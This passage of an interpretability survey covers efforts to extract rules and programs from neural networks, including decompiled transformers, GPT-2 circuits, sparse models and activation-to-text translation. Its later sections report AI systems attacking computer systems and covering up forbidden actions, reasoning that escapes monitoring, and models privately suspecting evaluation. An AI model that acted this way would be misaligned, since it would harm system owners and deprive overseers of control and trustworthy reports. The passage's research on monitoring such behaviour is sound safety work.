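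Researchers can test an interpretability method on a compiled network by comparing the result with the known program. But these networks are much tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues made theirs a little more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important features in superposition.

Converting weights into a program is harder. Researchers have tried both training special networks that are easy to convert and decompiling ordinary ones.

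### Networks trained to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that every setting of its weights corresponds to a program. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream. Each attention head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and attends to exactly one position. Each MLP is a lookup table with a few inputs.

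These restrictions make training difficult because gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a head either reads a variable or doesn't. The researchers therefore trained probabilities over the possible choices, gradually sharpened them, and kept the most probable choice at the end. A fixed procedure then converted the network into Python code that gives exactly the same outputs.

One task used strings such as "a1b2b2a", where the right answer is 1 because a 1 followed the earlier "a". The trained network got every new example right. Its Python code is readable to anyone who knows the language, and it contains an induction head: one head fetches the token from the previous position, and the next finds a number that followed an earlier occurrence of the current letter.

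The programs scored over 99% on five of seven standard tasks (which included reversing and sorting a string), 98.4% on another and 75.7% on the last. But the inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks with brackets. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs scored far lower than ordinary transformers, with a gap of more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

The programs were also hard to follow. One that sorts strings of up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long. One of its heads attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the string and to a 4 from later positions, and finding that digit makes it a more likely output at the current position. A handwritten RASP program can sort with only two layers of one head each. So an exact program can still be a bag of heuristics, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. Friedman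 and colleagues mainly blame the training, since for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect program of the same form that training failed to find.

### Python from recurrent networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) went back to recurrent networks and automated the whole process. Their method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and checks whether its hidden states cluster into a grid. If they do, it labels the grid points with integers or bits and searches for short formulas that describe the moves between them.

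MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading language models, solved 30 when it had to work out the rule from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't. The researchers dropped every task that their networks failed to learn, so MIPS's 30 failures all came from extraction. In some cases, noise blurred the grid. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network seems to have used continuous quantities, which don't form a grid.

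For adding two binary numbers, MIPS recovered the school method. At each column, with digits x and y and a carry c, the program computes

digit = c XOR x XOR y

new carry = 1 if c + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

where XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The researchers then used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. No amount of testing could establish that for the network itself. The proof is about the program, though, and carries over to the network only as far as the two really match.

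Adding up the last five numbers shows how much the simplification step matters. From networks that had learned this task, the method without this step extracted a program full of lines like "next_a = -b+c+190". With the step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. A hidden state's coordinates, like those of a residual stream, can be mixed without changing what the network does, and the unsimplified program reproduced this mixing.

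### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from both methods. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Attention heads can only fetch a number from another position, and each small MLP combines just two numbers. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with soft choices and gradually hardens them.

To extract a program, the researchers test whether each head either fetches from a fixed distance back or fetches the largest or smallest recent number. For each MLP, they record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them.

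One task was to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, the extracted program computes

v = 3.57 (x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Few readers would recognise this as a rule. Multiplying it out gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which is

x + y − 2xy

apart from rounding in the printed coefficients. The formula gives 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

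The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. They reached 99% on adding binary numbers and 98% on checking brackets, but only 67% on dividing a binary number by 3 (div_3) and 2% on simulating a particle in a magnetic field (magnetic). MIPS had also failed on the last three of these. Zhang and colleagues note that their design may need more layers for longer inputs when a task requires carrying information from one step to the next. Long division requires this because each step depends on the previous remainder, which could explain the poor result on div_3. The benchmark somewhat favours the method because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express.

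The network learned a different program when its architecture changed. To find the larger of the last two numbers, it normally learned to compute y + ReLU(x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With the MLPs removed, it learned to fetch the larger number with an attention head. Both programs are correct, but neither shows how an ordinary transformer does the task. This is the main weakness of building networks to be readable, because people who want to understand an existing model would have to train a replacement, which may work differently.

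### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with normally trained networks of the same design as GPT-2. They first translated each whole network into a program, however long, and then shortened the program.

The language, D-RASP, stays closer to a real transformer than the original RASP does. Its select operation gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its aggregate operation applies a softmax to the scores. A program starts with two variables, the token and the position, and builds all others from them. The translation extends the path expansion that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models, and creates a separate variable for every route through the network.

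Layer normalisation, the rescaling before each component, stands in the way of an exact translation. The amount of rescaling depends on how spread out the vector's entries are, and the researchers replace it with a constant:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β → (x − mean) γ′ + β

Here γ, β and ε are fixed numbers in the original network, and γ′ is the new constant. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement doesn't change the network's outputs, a D-RASP program computes exactly the same function.

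The full program for one network with four layers and four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines, because the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer and attention scores need a line for every pair of variables. Each attention head can copy every existing variable, so four heads turn 2 variables into 10. Giving each of these its own MLP operation doubles the number to 20. After four layers, there are 20,000 variables.

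To shorten the program, the researchers put a gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant, which is a form of ablation. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original. They start with connections between whole components and then move to finer ones, so they never have to write out the full program.

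They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named operations from a library. For example, "k == q" means that the key must equal the query, and "k == q−1" picks the position just before the current one. They keep a replacement only if the program still matches the network. About a third of the select operations and a fifth of the MLP operations in the published programs were named this way. A person has to interpret the others by looking at their tables or at examples of what they do.

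Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must have the same top prediction as the network at every position that was scored during training. This is strict for tasks with long answers. If a program matched the network on 90% of inputs when copying 100-token strings, and disagreements were independent across tokens, the two would agree on about 99.9% of individual tokens. For a task with a one-token answer, the program could disagree with the network one time in ten and still pass.

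### The extracted copying program

One network learned to copy a list of numbers with no repeats. Suppose it has read "14 23 6 9" and a separator, and has already written "14 23". The extracted program finds the next number as follows:

1. Every position selects the position before it ("k == q−1") and stores the token from there in a variable called a1. At the position of the 6, a1 is 23.
2. The current position selects the position where a1 equals the current token ("k == q"). The current token is 23, so it selects the position of the 6.
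3. Aggregate copies the token at that position, 6, into a variable called a2.
4. A multiple of the identity matrix turns a2 into logits, which makes 6 the most probable next token.

The program handles the separator specially so that it starts with the first number. It stops when it has nothing left to copy because it has a constant bias towards the end marker.

The program consists of an induction head and the previous-token head that feeds it. The pipeline produced it automatically and named every operation. The library helped, because people who knew about RASP and induction had stocked it with operations like these. But pruning had reduced the network to these few steps before the pipeline named them.

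The program is also more compact and more general than a circuit diagram. The number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit traced on particular prompts would link the final prediction to many positions. The program covers all of them with one select operation and applies to lists of any length.

Other programs are just as compact. To sort a list, a network repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Another network checks strings of brackets nested at most four deep. Its attention is uniform, so it computes each symbol's share of the text rather than its count. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the network uses the marker's share as the unit for counting. After the start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The opening brackets lead the closing ones by 1/4, which equals the start marker's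 share, so one bracket is still open. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as the lead is less than four times the start marker's share.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training is called length generalisation. For each task, the researchers chose the network that did this best:

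| | Worked on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on long inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This pattern fits an earlier conjecture that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues credit the idea to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which proposed a version of RASP for models that predict one token at a time. The evidence had been indirect, because researchers could show that a short program existed but not that a trained network was running it. The extracted programs are the most direct evidence so far.

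The most striking reduction was for finding the most frequent character in a string. The program with 16,201,616 lines shrank to three: average the tokens, use each character's share as its logit, and predict the character with the largest. The starting number is a little misleading, since it is several times the number of weights in the network and mostly reflects how inefficient the translation is. A more informative case is a one-layer network for the same task, whose 56-line program shrank to an equivalent three lines, showing that two networks of very different depth had learned the same short method.

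Line counts can also hide complexity. The sorting program is short, but its first line contains a table that scores every number against every other, and the task uses 150 numbers. This table has a simple pattern that a person can see at a glance, but a table with no simple pattern would still count as part of a single line.

The link with length generalisation is strong but not exact. The researchers also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

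| Task | Worked on long inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no number repeated | 7 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no pair repeated | 10 | 7 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

Decompilation failed for at least three networks that generalised and succeeded for at least three that did not. For some tasks, networks trained with different seeds yielded different programs. The nine decompiled networks for copying in reverse yielded four distinct programs, while all ten for finding the most frequent character yielded the same one.

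### No short program, or a missed one?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks. They think a network that breaks down on long inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so it contains no short program to extract. Alternatively, some of these networks may contain short programs that the method missed.

There is good evidence for the paper's view. When the pruning was repeated with the original layer normalisation instead of the linear replacement, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so the replacement can't explain those failures. The failures also followed performance more closely than architecture, since networks of similar size trained on the same task could differ both in how well they performed and in whether they failed.

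The three algorithmic tasks that failed are weaker evidence than they seem. On short inputs, the best network for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) was right 94% of the time, and the one for binary addition was right only half the time. A program that adds correctly can't match a network that gets half its sums wrong. These two failures mainly show that the networks hadn't learned the tasks properly. MIPS extracted short programs for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks, which can pass a single bit from one token to the next.

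Six other networks are more useful for deciding between the explanations, because they were nearly perfect on short inputs and did badly on long ones. Huang and colleagues tried decompiling them again, requiring a match only on short inputs, and succeeded with three. Those three contained a program for short inputs, and the first attempt had failed because the program also had to reproduce their erratic answers on long ones. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once layer normalisation was linear.

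The best evidence that the method misses short programs comes from the five formal languages where the network generalised but decompilation failed. One is "abab" repeated any number of times. A person can easily write a short program for this language, and it would match the network's output on every test string, since the network got them all right. The network may compute its outputs in a less tidy way, but it has only one layer and one head. The method also failed for brackets nested at most three deep, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be odd if only the network for depth three had no short program.

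In all five cases, the method failed because it couldn't make layer normalisation linear. The paper acknowledges that this failure can hide a short program, but suggests that such cases are uncommon. Five of 14 seems too many to call uncommon for formal languages, unless most of those five networks turn out to have no short program for other reasons.

Whether a short program exists also depends on the programming language. Another of the five formal languages contains strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This rule is easy to state in English, but theory predicts that C-RASP, a dialect that works by counting, can't express it. Huang and colleagues prove that an important part of D-RASP has exactly the same power as C-RASP. Failure to extract a short program here may therefore be due to a limit of D-RASP rather than a lack of order in the network.

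Testing the method on networks with known programs could help measure how often it misses a program. Tracr can supply such networks, but they have no layer normalisation, so they would need changes before they could be used to test the step that failed.

### Small networks with one task each

The networks in these experiments have one to four layers, and each learned a single task with a small vocabulary. They handle position as GPT-2 does, while most newer language models do it differently. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because it has to cover grammar, facts and many unrelated skills. They suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and give induction heads as an example.

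Scale would also make each line of the program harder to read. In a network that sorts 150 numbers, a table of every token against every other has 22,500 entries, which fit in one picture. The same table for a language model would have billions of entries, as many as the bigram table.

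## Can rules be extracted from a real language model?

Huang and colleagues expected that short programs could describe only parts of a language model. Researchers have looked for such parts mostly in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. It is tiny by current standards, but it learned from ordinary web text, so the same weights handle names, web addresses, grammar and everything else.

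### A three-step rule for names

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together follow a simple rule:

1. Find the names in the text.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Predict the name that is left.

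At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it. The other heads include induction heads, which help detect the repeat; heads that make the right answer less likely; and backup heads that take over when researchers remove the name movers.

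Few results from a real language model come this close to a rule with a known mechanism. But Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from a small set of sentence templates, in which one of two names is repeated. The rule gives no answer for a sentence that repeats both names, and two answers if a third name occurs once. The prompts include neither case, so they can't show what the heads would do. Even within the templates, the three steps leave out that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, as well as the name itself.

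The same rule also fits networks that work differently. In the one-layer model that Adhikari trained on a stripped-down version of the task, one head adds both names to the output, while the other mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

Neither head uses the other's output, whereas GPT-2's heads work in a chain. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because the models had to learn many tasks at once.

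### From features to rules

Wang and colleagues found one rule for one kind of sentence. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to automatically extract rules from every attention head in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, with 2,048 features per head. For the inputs, they used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features each.

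Earlier feature maps, like the one for 36 + 59, usually took the attention pattern on a prompt as given. Friedman and colleagues wanted to explain the pattern as well. Write d_k for the direction of input feature k, and f_k(s) for how active it is at position s. The vector at that position is roughly

x_s ≈ Σ_k f_k(s) d_k

Putting this into the formula for attention scores gives one term for every pair of features, where q is active at the current position t and k at position s:

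score(t, s) = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(t) f_k(s) attn(q, k)

attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_QK d_k

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(t, s), as usual. If u is the direction that detects one of the head's output features, the activation of that feature is

σ( Σ_s A(t, s) Σ_k f_k(s) value(k) )

value(k) = uᵀ W_V d_k

where σ turns negative numbers into zero. This is the calculation behind the skip-trigram tables with features in place of tokens. The numbers attn(q, k) and value(k) don't depend on the text, so researchers can compute them once and look for three kinds of rule:

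- **Skip-gram rules:** attn(q, k) and value(k) are both high. If k occurs earlier and q is active now, the output feature becomes active. The researchers' illustration is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules:** attn(q, k) is high but value(k) is low or negative. Feature k takes attention away from the features that would have activated the output. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" could suppress "English" in this way, although Montreal is a Canadian city.
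- **Counting rules:** features of both kinds compete, and the result depends on how often each occurs.

In a simple counting rule, n tokens have a value of v each, m tokens have a value of −w each, and all get equal attention. The output feature is active only if nv is greater than mw. If v and w are equal, the feature is active only if the first kind of token outnumbers the second.

### "If ... then" and "twitter"

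One feature in the first layer is strongly active in phrases such as "If that's his attitude, then". The highest-scoring pairs include:

| Earlier feature | Value score | Current feature | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 |
| Both | 0.108 | position 69 | 0.074 |

The top row explains most of what this feature does, and anyone who speaks English can understand it. The bottom two are much less convincing. "Both ... én" isn't a recognisable pattern, and the test texts were only 64 tokens long, so they had no position 69. These entries look like the interference weights in the tiny one-layer model, which were also real connections with no apparent use.

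Another feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its main rule is "://" followed by "com". But it stays inactive for "http://twitter.com". The weights explain why:

| Earlier feature | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is almost zero, so the word suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention from "://". As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that every feature involved has an activation of 6 and that ten other tokens have an attention score of 0. The attention score for "://" is then 6 × 6 × 0.079, or 2.84, and it gets 63% of the attention. Adding "twitter", with a score of 3.49, cuts this to 29%. The input to the output feature falls from 0.45 to 0.18, and over 90% of the drop comes from the lost attention.

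B switched off a head in the same way in Shlegeris's four strings, but this model was trained on real text. The example also shows a weakness of the usual way of interpreting features, which is to look at the texts where they are most active. Those texts would be full of web addresses, and a reader would be unlikely to notice that Twitter's were missing.

Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few counting rules and don't say how common such rules are. For example, one feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

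### How well the rules fit

The 24,576 input features form about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. The researchers kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current features that attend to it most strongly. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from sample texts how much each pair affects the output feature. The final description is a list of pairs, and it predicts that the output feature will be active if any of them occurs.

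They tested such lists on 100 features from each head. Most features could be described well with around 100 skip-gram rules. When sample texts were used to help choose the pairs, fewer rules identified more of the cases where a feature was active, but they also produced more false alarms. The fit got worse in later layers, which also needed longer lists.

The test was easy, however. For each feature, the positive examples were the texts where it was most active, and the negative examples were random texts where its activation was zero. The final test used 50 of each. A rule that looked only for "then" would probably do well on the "If ... then" feature, because "then" is rare at a random position in a random text. A harder test would include texts with "then" but no "if". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unlikely to include such near misses and therefore makes false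 alarms look rarer than they are.

The test also barely measures whether a list captures absence rules. A text that contains "twitter" won't be among those where the web address feature is most active, so a list that ignores the exception does almost as well as one that includes it.

Friedman and colleagues give figures for how common these exceptions are that are hard to reconcile. For the first layer, the figure is over a fourth of features in the abstract and over a third of skip-gram features in the introduction. In the results section, it is "the majority" of skip-gram features, with no layer named. According to the appendix, absence rules become more common in higher layers, so "the majority" could refer to all layers together. The appendix has a chart of the share for each layer but doesn't list the numbers. The fourth and the third could both be right only if the researchers divided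 by different totals.

All of these figures count features for which some distractor exists, meaning an input feature that attracts more attention than the one in the best skip-gram rule and has a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, a feature could easily have a distractor that rarely matters. But between 5 and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. The researchers also added one to four copies of distractor words to the beginning of texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. This is good causal evidence for the first layer, the only one where they tried it.

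### What these rules leave out

The conditions of these rules are readable only in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds closely to a token. In later layers the inputs are the results of earlier rules, so a full description would have to include those rules and the MLPs in between, for which this method has no rules.

The output side of the rule is unfinished in every layer. The list for "If ... then" predicts when a particular feature of one head becomes active, but not the next word, because the researchers have no formal description of what the output feature does. If a rule must link a condition to an output of the network, these are only partial rules.

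Friedman and colleagues also assumed that the feature that attracts attention is the one that supplies the content. This is wrong for a head that always attends to the previous token but responds only if that token is an adjective, because the head attends by position while its value depends on the token's meaning.

The full list of rules would also be discouragingly long. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are about 295,000 output features. At 100 rules each, the list would have over 29 million lines, more than the roughly 28 million weights in the model's attention layers.

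### Training with fewer weights

A network with fewer connections should need fewer rules. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published transformers trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were unusually easy to read. One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers found this complete rule and its mechanism without a sparse autoencoder.

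But the circuit explains only one task, and the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. Their pipeline sets one weight to zero and finds the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model is then shown these places and writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to describe what they have in common, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word".

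To test a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the normal loss, L₀ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the description holds. The inverse is recovery calculated with the weight restored only where the description does *not* hold. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

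Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010 (real effects are usually much smaller). Restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 3.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 3.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, since otherwise the description "always" would pass by recovering the whole increase in loss.

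The researchers tested two sparse and two ordinary ("dense") models, sampling nonzero weights from their MLPs:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on one new text | Reliably passed across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
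| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns exactly. The last column is the best to use because it excludes the most chance matches. In the dense models, about one weight in eight passed on the original text and hardly any passed reliably on new texts, which shows how easily a language model can find a meaningless pattern.

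The sparse models have a large advantage even on the strictest test. That advantage is largest among the weights with a big effect on the loss, roughly a quarter of which had a reliable description. Most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, even though these models were built to be readable.

These descriptions give a rule's condition but not its result, while a circuit diagram has the opposite gap. For example, one weight in the model trained on stories matters near words like "called", "shouted" and "voice", but its description doesn't include which words the weight makes more likely. The researchers chose to explain *when* a weight matters as a starting point, and they accept that this isn't a full account of the weight.

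### Splitting the weights into parts

Training a sparse model doesn't help with a dense one that already exists. Parameter decomposition methods try to find readable parts in its weights. They write a weight matrix as a sum of components, each a matrix of the same size:

W = P₁ + P₂ + ... + P_n

The components are chosen so that only a few of them matter for any given input. In the simplest case, a component is the product of two vectors, P = abᵀ. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives

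Px = (b · x) a

which already looks like a rule: to the extent that b is present, add a. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up the activations on particular texts, this breaks up the machinery that produces them.

Researchers published several such methods in 2025, including APD, SPD and L3D. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results for dense models support the motivation behind them, since single weights in those models almost never had a reliable description. But the two researchers also caution that these methods look for components that are simple and rarely needed, so finding some doesn't prove that the network was organised that way. Raw weights don't have this problem, so the researchers preferred to work with models whose raw weights are readable.

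### Asking a language model to read the weights

In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could read a whole network rather than describe one weight at a time. He trained small convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude all the weights as plain text. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the networks. Although the classifiers weren't transformers, the problem of getting from numbers to a rule is the same.

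He was responding to a report by Takehi and colleagues, who had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights directly. It could read a small network's weights and name the game the network had learned to play. It also raised a language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's 0.8 billion weights.

Claude was good at local arithmetic. In one barely trained network, certain running averages stood near 0.729, which is 0.9³. Such averages normally start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each training step, so Claude concluded that the network had trained for about three steps, which was right. It was much worse at working out what the networks were for:

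| What the network had learned to classify | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos of animals and vehicles | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a different order | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled afterwards | 7.8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 97.8% | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 80% |
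| Photos of fast food | 54.7% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photos from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

The network with reordered outputs is the most informative. Ahmed had moved four vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude identified from the weights that these four outputs belonged together, but it assumed the usual order and called them animals. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In the satellite network, it correctly found a feature for dark green that favoured output 4, but it called that output "frog" when the real class was "trees".

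So Claude found real structure in the numbers but filled in its meaning from memory. This kind of error is dangerous for anyone trying to extract rules, because "if dark green, then frog" sounds like a rule a network might have.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. A model with tools might do far better. Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights with the help of code, reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers. But predicting a network's output is different from having a rule for it. GPT-6 Astra's edit doesn't show that it found a rule either, since the edit could have come from a search for changes that work.

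### What the laboratories now want

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer prioritize full reverse engineering and now judge methods by their practical use. DeepMind's team chooses problems where it can measure progress on current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

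Lindsey's December 2026 update from Anthropic describes problems that rules like those in this section would not have solved in time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" at the moment it acted, and a list of millions of general rules would be a slow way to find out.

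Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Is a translated activation a rule?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector h into text, and the other learns to turn that text back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both to make ĥ as close to h as possible. If the text leaves out something important about h, the vector is harder to reconstruct, so training should make the texts more informative. By the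 researchers' measures, it did for all three Claude models they tried.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their main examples with other methods. This was worthwhile because the training doesn't explicitly reward texts for being true or even readable, so the two copies could come to use words in a way that a human reader would misunderstand.

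A text such as "The model suspects that this is a test" describes what one activation contains at one point in one prompt. It isn't a rule, because it leaves out what the model will do as a result and which other prompts would produce the same suspicion. It is closer to an entry in the thought log that Chalmers proposed.

This description could still supply the condition of a rule. Researchers could collect the prompts where it appears, check whether the model behaves differently on them, and then remove the suspicion from the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. If it did, "when the model suspects a test, it refuses more often" would be a rule with causal support for the kinds of prompts they had tried. This rule would describe the model at a much higher level than "If ... then" does. But it wouldn't explain how the weights produce the suspicion, so it couldn't replace a circuit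 for predicting when the suspicion will arise.

### Those who still want the whole network

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, still wants to study whole networks directly. His strongest evidence that this can work comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which he and Olah first saw what looked like superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense to them. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with existing architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn. He now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, and he calls the retrained model the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

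For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He estimates that most of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that don't have one main job have two related ones, which leaves 2 to 4% of all poles not yet understood. Many neurons also have offshoots. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rule for this neuron would have to list alternatives, like the skip-gram lists for GPT-2, but its training history would explain why those alternatives belong together.

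According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in his work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. The same post says that one original reason for reverse engineering was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Anticipating such behaviour requires more than knowing what a neuron responds to in ordinary text.

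Cammarata's plan is more realistic than it would have been in 2022 because it relies on AI agents to run the experiments. Wang and colleagues had to work out the roles of 26 heads themselves, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's pipeline works without human inspection of individual weights. The pair hope to use it on frontier models once someone finds the right parts to describe. Agents could then write and test millions of rules, although a person would still need a way to find the few that matter for a particular question.

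## How can anyone tell that an extracted rule is the one the network uses?

If AI agents write millions of rules, many will give the same answers as the network but use a different method. Comparing outputs can't identify those rules, even on a task with only four possible inputs.

### Two networks that agree on everything

XOR takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two tiny networks that compute it, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

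Network A: n = ReLU(1 − x − y), b = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = 1 − n − b

Network B: r = ReLU(x − y), s = ReLU(y − x), output = r + s

| x | y | n | b | Output of A | r | s | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A follows the rule "answer 1 unless neither bit is 1 or both are". Network B follows the rule "answer 1 if only x is 1 or only y is 1". Both rules give the same outputs, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which rule either network uses. The networks' neurons differ, though, and the difference is easy to see with only two neurons.

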